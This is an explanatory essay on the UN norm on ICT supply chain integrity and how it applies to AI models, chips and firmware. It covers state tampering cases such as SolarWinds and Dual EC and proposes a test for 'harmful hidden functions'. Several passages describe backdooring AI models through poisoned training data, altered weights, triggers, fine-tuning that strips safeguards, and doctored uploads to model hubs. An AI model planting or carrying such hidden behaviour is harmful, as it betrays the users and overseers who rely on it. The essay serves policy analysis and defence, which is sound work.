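# The UN supply chain integrity norm and the AI model and hardware supply chain

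## What does the UN supply chain norm say, and what does an AI supply chain consist of?

The supply chain integrity norm is one of eleven voluntary norms that a group of United Nations experts drew up in 2015 for how states use information and communications technology (ICT), the UN's term for digital hardware, software and networks. It covers the route a digital product takes to its users, through designers, factories, programmers, distributors and repair shops, any of whom could change the product. In 2015 that product was usually a router, a phone or a program written line by line. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added other kinds of product, including models stored as files of several billion numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and governments now have to work out how the norm's two sentences apply to them.

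### The text and its standing

The norm is item (i) in paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), so diplomats call it norm 13(i), or norm (i) for short. It reads: "States should take reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain so ..."

Under both sentences, states are expected to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. A government that has taken reasonable steps has followed the first even if a tampered product still gets through, and a government that seeks to prevent hidden functions has not promised that none exist. The experts did not define "harmful hidden function", and their wording varies. In the norm, states are to prevent the *use* of such functions, but in the summary at the front of the same report they are to prevent their *proliferation*, which would put more emphasis on trade and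 spread and less on whoever switches the function on. In a list of voluntary measures for building trust between governments, the experts also suggested that states share information about hidden functions they have identified in products. A separate norm, 13(j), covers the reporting of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit whether or not anybody put them there on purpose.

The report was written by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), one of a series of small groups that the UN has convened on this subject. Twenty states each sent an expert, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and agreed the report by consensus, which may account for some of the vagueness. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, calling on all member states to be guided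 by the report in their use of ICT (United Nations, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2015).

Because the norm is "voluntary, non-binding", a state that disregards it breaks no law by doing so, and no court can hold the state to the norm as such. The experts added that norms do not limit or forbid anything that international law otherwise allows. Other governments can still measure a state's conduct against an expectation that the state itself has endorsed, and complain in public when it falls short. The experts also conceded that some countries, particularly developing ones, might not be able to carry out the norms until they had the capacity.

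Governments disagree about how much such a standard is worth. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, traced the argument through the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), where all states could discuss the norms until July 2025. No state went on record against the norms, but Cuba and Iran complained that the 2015 process had left most countries out. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua doubted that voluntary norms could keep the peace, and Russia argued that keeping them voluntary benefits only the states with the most developed ICT capabilities. Canada, Germany and the United States, among others, replied that the problem was poor compliance with the existing rules and norms, and opposed a new treaty. The wording of norm (i) has not changed in ten years, and only the guidance around it has developed.

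### The guidance of 2021

Two UN bodies returned to the norm in 2021. The first was an earlier OEWG. Its March report, as reproduced in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database, restates the norm and adds only that states should protect the supply chain "including through the development of objective cooperative measures". The second was a new GGE of experts from 25 states, which finished its work in May. Its text, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), provides what the experts called an additional layer of understanding for each of the eleven norms. Paragraphs 56 to 59 cover norm (i) and are still the fullest official account of what states should do under it.

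Paragraph 56 gives the reason for the norm. Users need to be able to trust ICT, and the experts judged that secure supply chains were increasingly important to that trust, international security and economic development.

Paragraph 57 suggests four "reasonable steps" that states can take under the norm's first sentence. The first is to set up a national framework for supply chain risk management, meaning a regular procedure for finding out who supplies what, what could go wrong and what to do about it. The experts asked that the framework be "comprehensive, transparent, objective and impartial" and consistent with the state's international obligations. They also suggested that its risk assessments weigh the benefits and risks of new technologies. The second step is to "objectively" promote good practice among suppliers and vendors, so that buyers in other countries can trust the products.

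The other two steps concern relations between states. States should pay more attention to how all of them can compete and innovate on an equal footing, while also safeguarding national security and the public interest. The experts did not rank these aims, so a government that bars a foreign supplier and a government that objects to the ban can each cite one of them in support. Finally, states can cooperate by exchanging good practice and developing common rules and standards for supply chain security that work across borders.

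Paragraph 58 gives guidance on the norm's second sentence and refers to harmful hidden functions "including backdoors". A backdoor is a concealed behaviour or means of access that someone put into a product on purpose, and this phrase is the closest the UN texts come to defining harmful hidden functions. The paragraph then lists three kinds of measures that states can take. First, they can require vendors to build in safety and security throughout a product's life, starting with its design, and can consider independent and impartial certification, in which an outside body tests a product and vouches for it. Second, they can pass laws that protect data and privacy. Third, they can adopt measures that prohibit "the introduction of harmful hidden functions" and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that may compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and networks. Security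 engineers use these three terms as a standard checklist. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and programs stay unaltered, and availability means that the system keeps working.

"Introduction" covers more than "use", the word in the 2015 text. A manufacturer who builds in a backdoor and never opens it has introduced a hidden function without using it. But the experts wrote only that states "can consider" these measures at the national level, so the measures are optional. There is a separate dispute over whether the prohibition covers a state's own intelligence services. In paragraph 59, the experts ask states to keep encouraging companies and civil society to help secure ICT. The General Assembly welcomed the guidance in resolution 76/19, so it has much the same political standing as the norm.

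### AI among the threats, but not under the norm

The OEWG of 2021–2025 tried to turn this guidance into steps a ministry could follow. An annex to the 2024 UN progress report contains a voluntary checklist of eight actions for norm (i), six for governments to take at home and two that need cooperation with other countries. Nearly all repeat the 2021 guidance, and none mentions AI. Kastelic records more specific suggestions from individual delegations. Japan and Italy suggested software bills of materials, which list every component in a program. Italy also proposed national certification schemes in line with international standards, and Singapore favoured security labels for internet-connected devices.

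States adopted their last text on the subject, the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), on 11 July 2025. The report covers supply chains first under threats and then under norms. In paragraph 23, under threats, states expressed concern about harmful hidden functions and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, particularly where these affect international peace and security. They called the threat to supply chain integrity significant and recommended security by design, which means building in protection from the start of the design process.

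In paragraph 26, states described AI as an emerging technology that could create weaknesses and defences, and noted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had made malicious activity easier for people with little skill. They also "underscored the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems" and extended this to the data used to train AI models, which is the closest the OEWG came to discussing an AI supply chain.

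Items (e) to (h) of paragraph 34 cover norm (i). States repeated two of the four steps from 2021, good practice by vendors and international cooperation, but left out national risk frameworks and equal footing. They also left out certification and the measures that prohibit hidden functions, although elsewhere in the report they recognised the 2021 guidance as a whole. They proposed safeguards against the malicious use of commercially available hacking tools, wanted product security to come before speed to market, and stressed the role of private companies. None of the four items mentions AI.

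Norm (i) is best read as applying to AI products, though states have agreed nothing about how. An AI model is software that runs on hardware, and both are ICT on any reading. States named no particular technology under the norm, and cloud services, 5G networks and connected devices also appear only among the threats. In addition, the 2021 experts asked governments to consider new technologies in their risk assessments. Some delegations wanted new norms specifically for AI, but that does not imply that the general norm excludes it. Kastelic lists a South African proposal on AI-powered operations and attacks on AI systems, and one from Bangladesh that AI built into ICT systems be transparent, accountable and unbiased. Neither won consensus, and the South African proposal covers attacks well beyond the supply chain.

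The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The discussion has moved to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that the forum held its first substantive session in July 2026.

### What goes into an AI product

Outside the UN, several governments have listed what an AI supply chain contains. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand cyber security centre's edition of a joint guide for organisations, names five kinds of component: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists the partner agencies, which come from Australia, Canada, Japan,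 New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. An earlier edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), states that an attacker could use a weak component to expose the training data, degrade the system or run malicious code on it. These effects correspond closely to breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties named in the UN guidance.

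Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, divides the data side more finely, into seven components: training data, testing data, the models themselves, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software through which other programs reach a model (application programming interfaces and software development kits). Sherman found that ordinary security practice, such as encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring, could deal with many of the risks to these components. The poisoning of training data and the "neural backdoor", a hidden behaviour inside the model, did not fit this approach. The split roughly matches the one between the norm's two sentences, since many threats to the integrity of an AI supply chain are familiar to security engineers, while a hidden function in a model is a newer kind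 of problem.

Suppose a tax office wants a chatbot to answer letters, and wants to run it on its own machines so that taxpayers' data stay in the building. It picks an open-weight model from a foreign company. Anyone can download and run such a model, but developers usually don't release the training data.

**Training data.** Developers first train the model on text, often trillions of words from websites, books, program code and records of conversations. They choose and filter this text, but they do not control the millions of websites it comes from. Anyone who can publish on those sites can plant material there, hoping the model will learn from it, which engineers call data poisoning. Developers also set some data aside for testing. In Sherman's example, a program learns to recognise cats from one set of pictures and is then tested on pictures that were not in that set. Someone who tampered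 with the test data could make a bad model appear sound.

**Training and weights.** A language model is a very large formula. It takes in a stretch of text and gives out, for every possible next fragment of a word, the probability that this fragment follows. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and most of them start out random. During training, a program feeds in text with the continuation held back, measures how badly the model predicted it, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have done better. It then moves the weight a little that way. In the simplest version of the method, a weight $w$ becomes

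$$w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the size of the error, the fraction measures how $L$ changes as $w$ changes, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. After a great many steps the weights hold whatever patterns helped with prediction. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, makes a file of 140 gigabytes.

Engineers don't pick these numbers one by one, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, which makes the norm harder to apply. An inspector who suspects a backdoor in a conventional program can ask for the source code and look for the lines that open it. A model's source is its training data and training procedure, and the tax office has probably received neither.

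The developer controls this stage. An employee or intruder with access to the training run could add examples, or alter the weights directly, so that a certain input, called the trigger, causes a behaviour that nobody else expects. Sherman notes that changing the architecture, the plan by which the formula combines its numbers, could have the same effect.

**Fine-tuning.** After its main training, a model can continue text but does not yet answer questions very helpfully. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it again on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as good answers to typical requests. This adjusts the same weights with the same arithmetic but takes far less computing power. Once the weights are public, a university, company or hobbyist can also fine-tune a copy, for example for tax law, and publish it under a new name. They control the new version,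 and can add a hidden behaviour or remove a safeguard that the original developer put in.

The 2021 guidance fits this stage poorly. Its measures work through vendors, which a government can regulate because they sell something. A hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model has no contract with the tax office and may have no connection to its country.

**The model hub.** The tax office downloads its model from a hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. The download contains the weights, a description of the architecture and settings such as the rules for cutting text into fragments. The company behind the hub controls the site, and each account holder controls the files under that account. A thief with the right password could therefore swap the files, and an impostor could upload a doctored copy under a similar name. A checksum, a short code calculated from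 the whole file, offers some protection. If the tax office's checksum matches the one the developer published through a channel the thief does not control, the file has not changed on the way. A matching checksum does not show whether anyone tampered with the model during training. "Integrity" in the norm's first sentence can mean that a product arrived as its maker released it, and a model can meet that definition and still contain a backdoor.

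**Software libraries.** To run the weights, the tax office installs libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that load the file and carry out the arithmetic. PyTorch is a widely used one. Each library relies on others, so one installation can bring in dozens of packages from as many sources. The companies and volunteers who maintain these packages control the code. A maintainer, or someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, could add code that copies passwords or taxpayers' letters to an outside server. This stage is the closest to the supply chain that diplomats knew in 2015, and software bills of materials apply to it with little change.

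The model's arithmetic runs on **AI accelerators**, chips built to train or run AI models by doing many multiplications at once. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. The developer trained the model on thousands of them, and the tax office may need only a few to run it. Usually one company designs the chip, another manufactures it, and others supply the memory and assemble the server. These firms may be in four or five countries. Each controls its own step, so a designer or manufacturer could add a circuit that does more than the specification allows, though a change made at the factory would have to escape the designer's tests.

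Chips also carry firmware, which is software stored on the device itself. It starts the hardware and manages things such as power, temperature and memory before any ordinary program runs. The manufacturer writes the firmware and can usually update it after the sale, so someone who gained control of the update process could alter a chip that was secure when it left the factory. Software that runs on top of the firmware, including the libraries that run the model, generally has to accept the firmware's information about the hardware without being able to check it.

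Many organisations hold none of these parts. If the tax office rented a chatbot instead, it would send its letters to a provider's data centre and receive the answers through an application programming interface. The provider would control the weights, the libraries and the chips, and could change any of them at any time. The office could not check the model file or inspect the firmware, so it would have to rely on its contract and the chatbot's answers.

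## Does the norm forbid states to tamper with products, or only ask them to protect supply chains?

Governments tamper with products too. An intelligence service can plant a backdoor in a router, a cipher machine or a software update to spy on whoever buys it, and could also alter an AI model or the chip it runs on. Under norm (i), governments should protect their supply chains against such interference. The 2015 experts did not spell out whether governments should also refrain from it themselves, and governments, companies and researchers have disagreed about this since.

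### The narrow and the broad reading

Other norms in the same list directly address a state's own operations. Under norm (f), a state "should not conduct or knowingly support" activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Norm (k) uses the same words to protect other countries' computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks, but doesn't require a breach of international law. Norm (i), the supply chain norm, uses "take reasonable steps" and "seek to prevent" instead.

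On the narrow reading, that difference is decisive, because the experts could have written a ban but chose weaker wording for supply chains. On this reading, a government follows norm (i) by supervising vendors, testing products and cooperating with other countries, while other rules, if any, cover what its spies do to a foreign shipment. The 2021 UN guidance fits this reading well. Under norm (f), the experts encouraged laws to keep activities "conducted or supported by a State" in line with the norm. Under norm (k), they suggested that states declare publicly that they will not use their emergency teams for malicious activity abroad. The four paragraphs on norm (i) contain nothing comparable about a state's own operations.

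The broad reading, that the norm forbids states to tamper with products, starts from its second sentence, which says that states should seek to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. If a state should seek to prevent their use, it can hardly insert them itself. Supporters can also point to the opening of the 2021 guidance, where the experts called on states to "avoid and refrain from" any use of ICT that is not in line with the norms. That appeal covers all eleven norms, however each is worded.

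Civil society groups took this view while the first OEWG was still negotiating. Canada had drafted guidance under which states would take steps against the spread of malicious tools and encourage the legitimate work of researchers, companies and law enforcement. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint civil society feedback on the Open-ended Working Group*, fourteen signatories, including Access Now and the Internet Society, proposed adding that protecting the supply chain "requires that states refrain from mandating backdoor access" to hardware and software. They also wanted governments to stop stockpiling tools for offensive operations. The guidance the GGE agreed in 2021 includes neither point.

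Paragraph 58(c) of that guidance, on measures that prohibit the introduction of harmful hidden functions, is the strongest textual support for the broad reading. It mentions functions that compromise confidentiality, so it covers a backdoor built only for spying. A law that forbids everyone to introduce such functions would also bind the country's own agencies, unless it exempted them. But the measure is optional and national. A government could ban hidden functions in products sold at home, exempt its intelligence service, and keep altering products bound for other countries without contradicting the paragraph's wording.

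The narrow reading seems to get more support from paragraph 33 of the OEWG's last text, the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025). In that paragraph, states repeated the experts' 2015 point that norms are not meant to prohibit conduct that international law permits. Canada had proposed a similar safeguard to the first OEWG, which said that the norms and the guidance do not "alter or diminish in any way" a state's existing rights (recorded in an annex to a 2021 United Nations report). No treaty bans espionage in general, and many governments regard it as lawful or at least not forbidden. If they are right, the argument goes, norm (i) cannot forbid a backdoor used for espionage.

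This argument is too broad, because paragraph 33 applies to every norm. If lawful conduct could never fall short of a norm, norm (k) would add nothing to the law either, and states would have had little reason to write it. States described norms in paragraph 33 as guidance on what counts as responsible behaviour, and in the paragraph before it as expectations against which the international community can assess a state's conduct. The two paragraphs are consistent if a norm creates no legal prohibition but still allows other governments to call a lawful act irresponsible. Where tampering does break international law, for instance because it amounts to intervention in another state's internal affairs, paragraph 33 does not excuse it.

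Other parts of the 2025 report fit the broad reading less well. The safeguards that states proposed under norm (i) against commercial hacking tools would only keep their purchase, export and use "consistent with international law", and in their list of threats states accepted that such tools could be used lawfully. They evidently did not think that norm (i) had ended government hacking. However, a hacking tool differs from a tampered product because it may exploit an existing flaw without adding one for every other customer.

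So the norm does not ban tampering, but it does give states grounds to object to some of it. If a state puts a backdoor into a product on general sale, other states can fairly say that it is creating what it agreed to seek to prevent. That objection is much weaker when a state alters one device on its way to a single target, because the state can still claim to be keeping hidden functions out of products in general.

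### Attempts to write an explicit ban

Several groups have proposed wording for the missing sentence. One is the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent body backed by two research organisations, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute. Its *Norm Package Singapore* (2018) proposes that states and private actors "should not tamper with products and services in development and production", or let others do so, if this "may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The commission had in mind things like operating systems, routers, chip designs and encryption standards. It counted tampering with updates as well as at the factory, and noted that a weakness may be used long after it is planted.

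The commission also conceded that states may find it useful to weaken products that their adversaries use. Its ban therefore covers tampering with a whole product line, while its commentary allows a state to intercept and alter "a limited number of end-user devices" for military espionage or criminal investigations. Global Partners Digital (2019), a London organisation that works on human rights online, objected that the wording could support tampering that harms the security of cyberspace, and asked the commission to delete the condition about substantial impairment. The commission kept the condition in *Advancing Cyberstability* (Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, 2019), the fact sheet for its final report, which lists the norm third of eight. A state caught tampering can therefore still argue that the damage was not substantial.

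Levite (2019) proposed a more detailed version of the same compromise in *ICT Supply Chain Integrity*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Levite interviewed current and former officials, and lawyers and security officers at large vendors, in countries including the United States, China and Israel. Levite found that states generally regard their own interventions as legitimate, and that several have passed laws to support them. China's cybersecurity law, for instance, requires companies to give technical support to national security investigations. Levite did not think a complete ban was possible or necessarily desirable, and proposed that governments renounce *systemic* interventions but keep *discrete* ones.

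An intervention is systemic if it affects every copy of a product, or a whole version, model or production line. It is discrete if it affects, say, one piece of industrial software on its way to one target. The distinction applies fairly easily to AI. A backdoor in a developer's published weights would be systemic, since everyone downloads the same file, while a doctored copy that reaches only one ministry would be discrete. Levite acknowledged grey areas, such as a limited production run made for a single customer.

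The distinction is useful partly because outsiders can check it, at least after the fact. If someone discovers an implant, the government responsible can invite others to examine other copies of the product and confirm that they are clean. Levite also recommended senior-level approval for every intervention, stricter conditions for those that change how a system performs than for those that only copy information, and built-in limits such as an expiry date. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had such limits. It spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere but did them no damage, because it acted only on the exact equipment configuration that the Iranians used, and it was programmed to stop copying itself after 24 June 2012.

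The scheme's weakness is that a promise about secret operations is hard to verify until one of them is exposed. Levite expected a commitment from even a few governments to put pressure on the rest. None of the main cyber powers has publicly made such a commitment.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of more than 150 technology companies, wanted to go further and asked the OEWG to adopt a twelfth norm. It proposed that states should not conduct, or allow anyone on their territory to conduct, operations that compromise the "general availability, security, integrity or confidentiality" of commercial ICT products, in particular through their update mechanisms. The proposal expressly includes operations "intended for espionage" if they affect products in general use. The norm would close the gap left by the narrow reading, though a state could still tamper with a single device.

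According to the companies, the existing norm has "clearly not been understood as a prohibition" on attacking supply chains. This is evidence of how the industry sees state practice, although the companies were proposing a new norm and so had a reason to find fault with the existing one. One of their examples, the 2021 attack through the American software company Kaseya, only partly fits the proposal. They listed it among state-sponsored operations, but US prosecutors charged a member of a criminal ransomware group over it. A government could still have breached the proposed norm by allowing the attack from its territory.

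China and Iran each proposed a text in the OEWG, and Kastelic reproduces both in a list of proposed new norms. China's text, which it submitted in writing in December 2021, is addressed to companies. Under it, providers of ICT products should "not install backdoors in their products and services to illegally obtain users' data" or to control users' systems. A provider that installs a backdoor because a national law requires it could argue that it obtained the data legally. The Chinese text also does not mention states that tamper with a company's product without the maker's knowledge.

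Under Iran's text, governments should "refrain from and prevent" the abuse of supply chains under their jurisdiction to create vulnerabilities in products and services. This is much closer than the other text to the ban that norm (i) contains under the broad reading, and it puts the duties to refrain and to prevent in one sentence. But it covers only supply chains that a state has developed or controls. That limit suits a country that buys most of its technology from others, because it would give up little and gain some protection from the United States and other large producers.

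None of the states' proposals won consensus, and the companies' norm did not become a UN norm either. Kastelic's list excludes proposals that only restated an existing norm, so under that classification the Chinese and Iranian texts both go beyond norm (i). This is one researcher's judgment, and governments may propose a text just to clarify an existing duty. Still, it is hard to explain why governments would negotiate over a ban on tampering if they all believed one already existed.

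### How states have behaved

Five well-known operations test the readings against practice. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a document that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. It described how staff intercepted routers and servers being shipped to foreign targets, installed implants and sent the equipment on. One photograph showed staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, whose chief executive complained to President Obama. In Levite's terms, these were discrete interventions. The Global Commission's exception might also cover them, though a router serves a whole network and is not obviously an end-user device.

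Norm (i) did not exist yet, so nobody could cite it. Brazil and Germany had already brought Snowden's wider disclosures to the General Assembly, but as a matter of privacy. The resolution they sponsored is now one of those that states should respect under norm (e), on human rights. The group that wrote norm (i) first met two months after the photograph appeared, and its members included an American expert. The experts almost certainly knew about the practice. They may have said nothing about it because some governments did not want to give it up.

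A second case surfaced in December 2015, six days before the General Assembly endorsed the norms. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Part of the problem was Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that a device uses to make its encryption keys. The NSA had promoted the method, and the US standards agency had published it in 2006.

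Dual EC relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, and on a rule for multiplying such points by whole numbers. The device keeps a secret number $s$. In a simplified version, it puts out the horizontal coordinate of $sQ$ as its random number and keeps the horizontal coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret. Now suppose that someone knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.$$

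An eavesdropper who knows $d$ and sees one output can work back to $sQ$, multiply it by $d$ to get the next secret, and predict every later number. Nobody can calculate $d$ from $P$ and $Q$ in any realistic time, but whoever chose the points could have picked $d$ first and derived one point from the other.

Juniper had substituted its own $Q$. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's $Q$ with another and could then decrypt traffic that customers believed to be private. The design already allowed whoever chose $Q$ to hold a secret key, so the intruder had to change only $Q$.

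Journalists using Snowden's documents blamed the NSA for the weakness in Dual EC, but the agency has never acknowledged responsibility. Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress that an unnamed national government was behind the change to its firewalls, and Bloomberg pointed in 2021 to hackers linked to China. No government has formally accused another over the affair, and none appears to have cited norm (i). The affair is still a strong practical argument for forbidding systemic tampering, because one government probably wanted the weakness for its own use and another ended up benefiting from it.

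The longest-running case came to light only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than a hundred countries, and the agencies had many of the machines rigged so that they could read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The operation therefore overlapped for about three years with the norm, which the United States had publicly endorsed.

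On the narrow reading, the criticism would fall first on Switzerland. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. A government that knowingly lets a manufacturer on its territory sell rigged machines has not taken reasonable steps to protect the supply chain. The inquiry held the Swiss authorities partly responsible, but it judged them under Swiss arrangements for overseeing intelligence. Here too, no government seems to have made a formal complaint under norm (i).

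Governments assigned blame most clearly in the SolarWinds case. In 2020, intruders added a backdoor to an update of Orion, a network management program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The intruders then explored the networks of a much smaller number, including nine US federal agencies and around a hundred companies. The operation was systemic by Levite's definition because every customer who installed the update received the backdoor, even though the intruders spied on only some of them.

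In April 2021, the United States blamed the operation on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Russia denied involvement. The United States objected to the scale of the operation and the burden on private companies, while allied governments spoke about responsible behaviour in general terms. None of them seems to have based its complaint on norm (i). A few weeks later, Russian and American experts both agreed to the 2021 guidance, including the paragraph about prohibiting hidden functions.

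Kastelic records that in later talks Denmark, Czechia and the United Kingdom pointed to specific incidents as evidence that states needed to discuss the norms on supply chain security further. The chapter does not name the incidents, and calling for discussion is much milder than accusing a state of a breach. Governments with capable intelligence services have an obvious reason to avoid such accusations. If the United States had called SolarWinds a violation of norm (i), it would have committed itself to the broad reading, and others could have applied that reading to the NSA.

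In the most violent case, somebody hid explosives, rather than spying tools, in pagers and walkie-talkies before they reached Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. On 17 September 2024, thousands of the pagers, which Hezbollah had distributed to its members, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. The walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about three thousand. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company that denied making them. Israel at first said nothing, but in November Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the pager operation.

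The pagers were a limited run of products for one customer, the grey area that Levite had described five years earlier. They also show why the number of altered devices is not enough to judge an operation. The Global Commission's exception for a few altered devices was meant for espionage and criminal investigations, and Levite wanted far stricter limits on operations with physical effects.

At the Security Council, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, argued that the law of armed conflict forbids booby traps in the form of apparently harmless portable objects. If he is right, the state responsible cannot rely on paragraph 33, because the pager attack was not otherwise consistent with international law. Governments have argued about the attack mainly under the law of armed conflict and have made little use of norm (i). The OEWG's final report, agreed ten months after the attack, does not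 mention the pagers or any other incident in its passage on supply chain threats.

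## When is a behaviour of an AI model a harmful hidden function?

No UN text defines the phrase "harmful hidden function". In their 2025 report to the United Nations, states used it again without explaining it, so a ministry whose AI model behaves oddly has no agreed wording to compare the behaviour with. The norm and its guidance still contain enough for a workable test, although no government has endorsed the one that follows and each part of it is open to argument. On this reading, a behaviour falls under the norm if five things are true:

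1. It belongs to an ICT product.
2. Somebody put it there on purpose.
3. Whoever put it there conceals it from the user.
4. It can harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems.
5. A state put it there, ordered it or failed to take reasonable steps against it.

Only the last condition concerns a state. A backdoor planted by a criminal is still a harmful hidden function, but other governments can complain about it under the norm only if a government contributed to it, even through neglect.

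Neither the norm nor the 2021 United Nations guidance on it says that a hidden function must be deliberate. That condition is an inference from the guidance, in which the experts gave backdoors as their example and wrote of the "introduction" of hidden functions, a word people don't usually use for something unintended. The experts also dealt with ordinary flaws separately, under norm (j), which involves no accusation.

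To be "hidden", a function must be concealed from the user, because the norm's first sentence is about the confidence of "end users". A maker who describes a function in documentation that users can read has not hidden it, even if few do.

The harm condition comes from paragraph 58(c), which refers to compromising confidentiality, integrity and availability. The test applies this condition to both hidden functions and exploited vulnerabilities. Grammatically, it could cover only the vulnerabilities, but it would be odd to judge those by their effects and have no such condition for hidden functions. Compromising any one of the three is enough, even though the paragraph says "and", because a backdoor built for spying breaches confidentiality but leaves integrity and availability intact. Because the experts wrote "may", a function can meet the condition before it causes any damage.

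A state's involvement is the hardest thing to establish. The experts warned that an activity's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government, and that governments should substantiate their accusations. A backdoor in a Chinese or American company's model therefore does not prove that the company's government ordered it. Governments also cannot inspect every model their companies release. Under norm (c), on the misuse of a state's territory, the experts did not expect states to monitor all ICT activity at home, and a similar limit makes sense here. A charge of neglect is most convincing when a government ignored a specific warning. Those who take the narrow reading of the norm would delete the words "put it there" and "ordered it", leaving neglect as the only ground for complaint.

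### Russian and American definitions

Russia and the United States, whose experts helped to negotiate the norm, both have official definitions of something similar.

Russian laboratories check security software for "undeclared capabilities" before certifying it. The concept goes back to *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации* (1999), a document on protection against unauthorised access to information by Gostekhkomissiya, then Russia's information security regulator. The document defines undeclared capabilities as functions that the software's documentation omits or misdescribes, and whose use could breach the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information. Such functions can be unintentional. The regulator used the term "software implant" for an undeclared capability that somebody inserted deliberately and that certain inputs trigger.

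A later glossary from Rosstandart, the Russian standards agency, *Информационные технологии. Основные термины и определения в области технической защиты информации* (2005), dropped the reference to harm. It counts any function missing from the documentation as an undeclared capability, which would include a harmless game hidden in a spreadsheet program.

American procurement law defines "supply chain risk" to help agencies decide when to exclude a supplier. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, whose definition DFARS's *239.7301 Definitions* (2026) repeats for Pentagon buyers, it is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert the system in order to spy on it or degrade it. *4.2301 Definitions*, part of the general federal purchasing rules, sets out a wider definition from 41 U.S.C. 4713. Under that definition, the risk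 can come from "any person", includes the extraction of data, and extends to ordinary government technology, including cloud services.

Neither American definition requires concealment. An unwanted function is presumably one that the government doesn't want, even if it is visible. Both definitions concern a risk, so an agency can act before anyone has introduced anything, but they do require malice. When the Pentagon consulted on its purchasing rule, one respondent asked it to clarify the phrase about unwanted functions and to recognise that malicious threats were only one class of threat. In the final rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), officials replied that the definition covered hardware and software and that the rule applied only to malicious threats, but they did not explain "unwanted".

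The definitions differ because they have different uses. A certification laboratory wants to keep dangerous software out and doesn't need to establish a motive. A government that accuses another of disregarding the norm should be able to show that the act was deliberate, which is a good reason to keep purpose and concealment in a test for the UN norm. A ministry choosing a model for its own staff isn't accusing anybody, so it can use the looser Russian standard and reject anything it can't explain.

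### Why AI models strain the test

The Russian procedure of 1999 shows what inspectors could do with ordinary software. Even at the lowest of four levels, the applicant hands over the source code, and the laboratory checks that it contains no surplus files and matches the program that users will run. At higher levels, the laboratory maps the possible routes through the program's procedures and compares them with the routes the program takes in tests. An implant might show up as code without a declared purpose or as an unexpected route.

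These checks reveal very little about a model, because a clean model and a backdoored one of the same design can use identical code. The trigger does not activate a separate branch of code. In the simplest designs, the computer carries out the same operations with or without the trigger, and only the numbers differ. The effects of a backdoor in a model closely fit the Russian definition of an implant. But that definition refers to "functional objects", such as procedures and branches, and a model's learned behaviour usually has no such part for an inspector to identify.

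Developers also can't list everything a model does. The trust requirements of FSTEC, the present Russian regulator (*Требования по безопасности информации, устанавливающие уровни доверия к средствам технической защиты информации*, 2020), oblige anyone seeking certification for a security tool to supply a list of all its functions. The developer of a large language model could not write such a list, because nobody specified the model's functions. Developers find out what a model can do by trying it, and users keep finding abilities and faults after its release. Under the Rosstandart glossary, most of what a chatbot does would be an undeclared capability.

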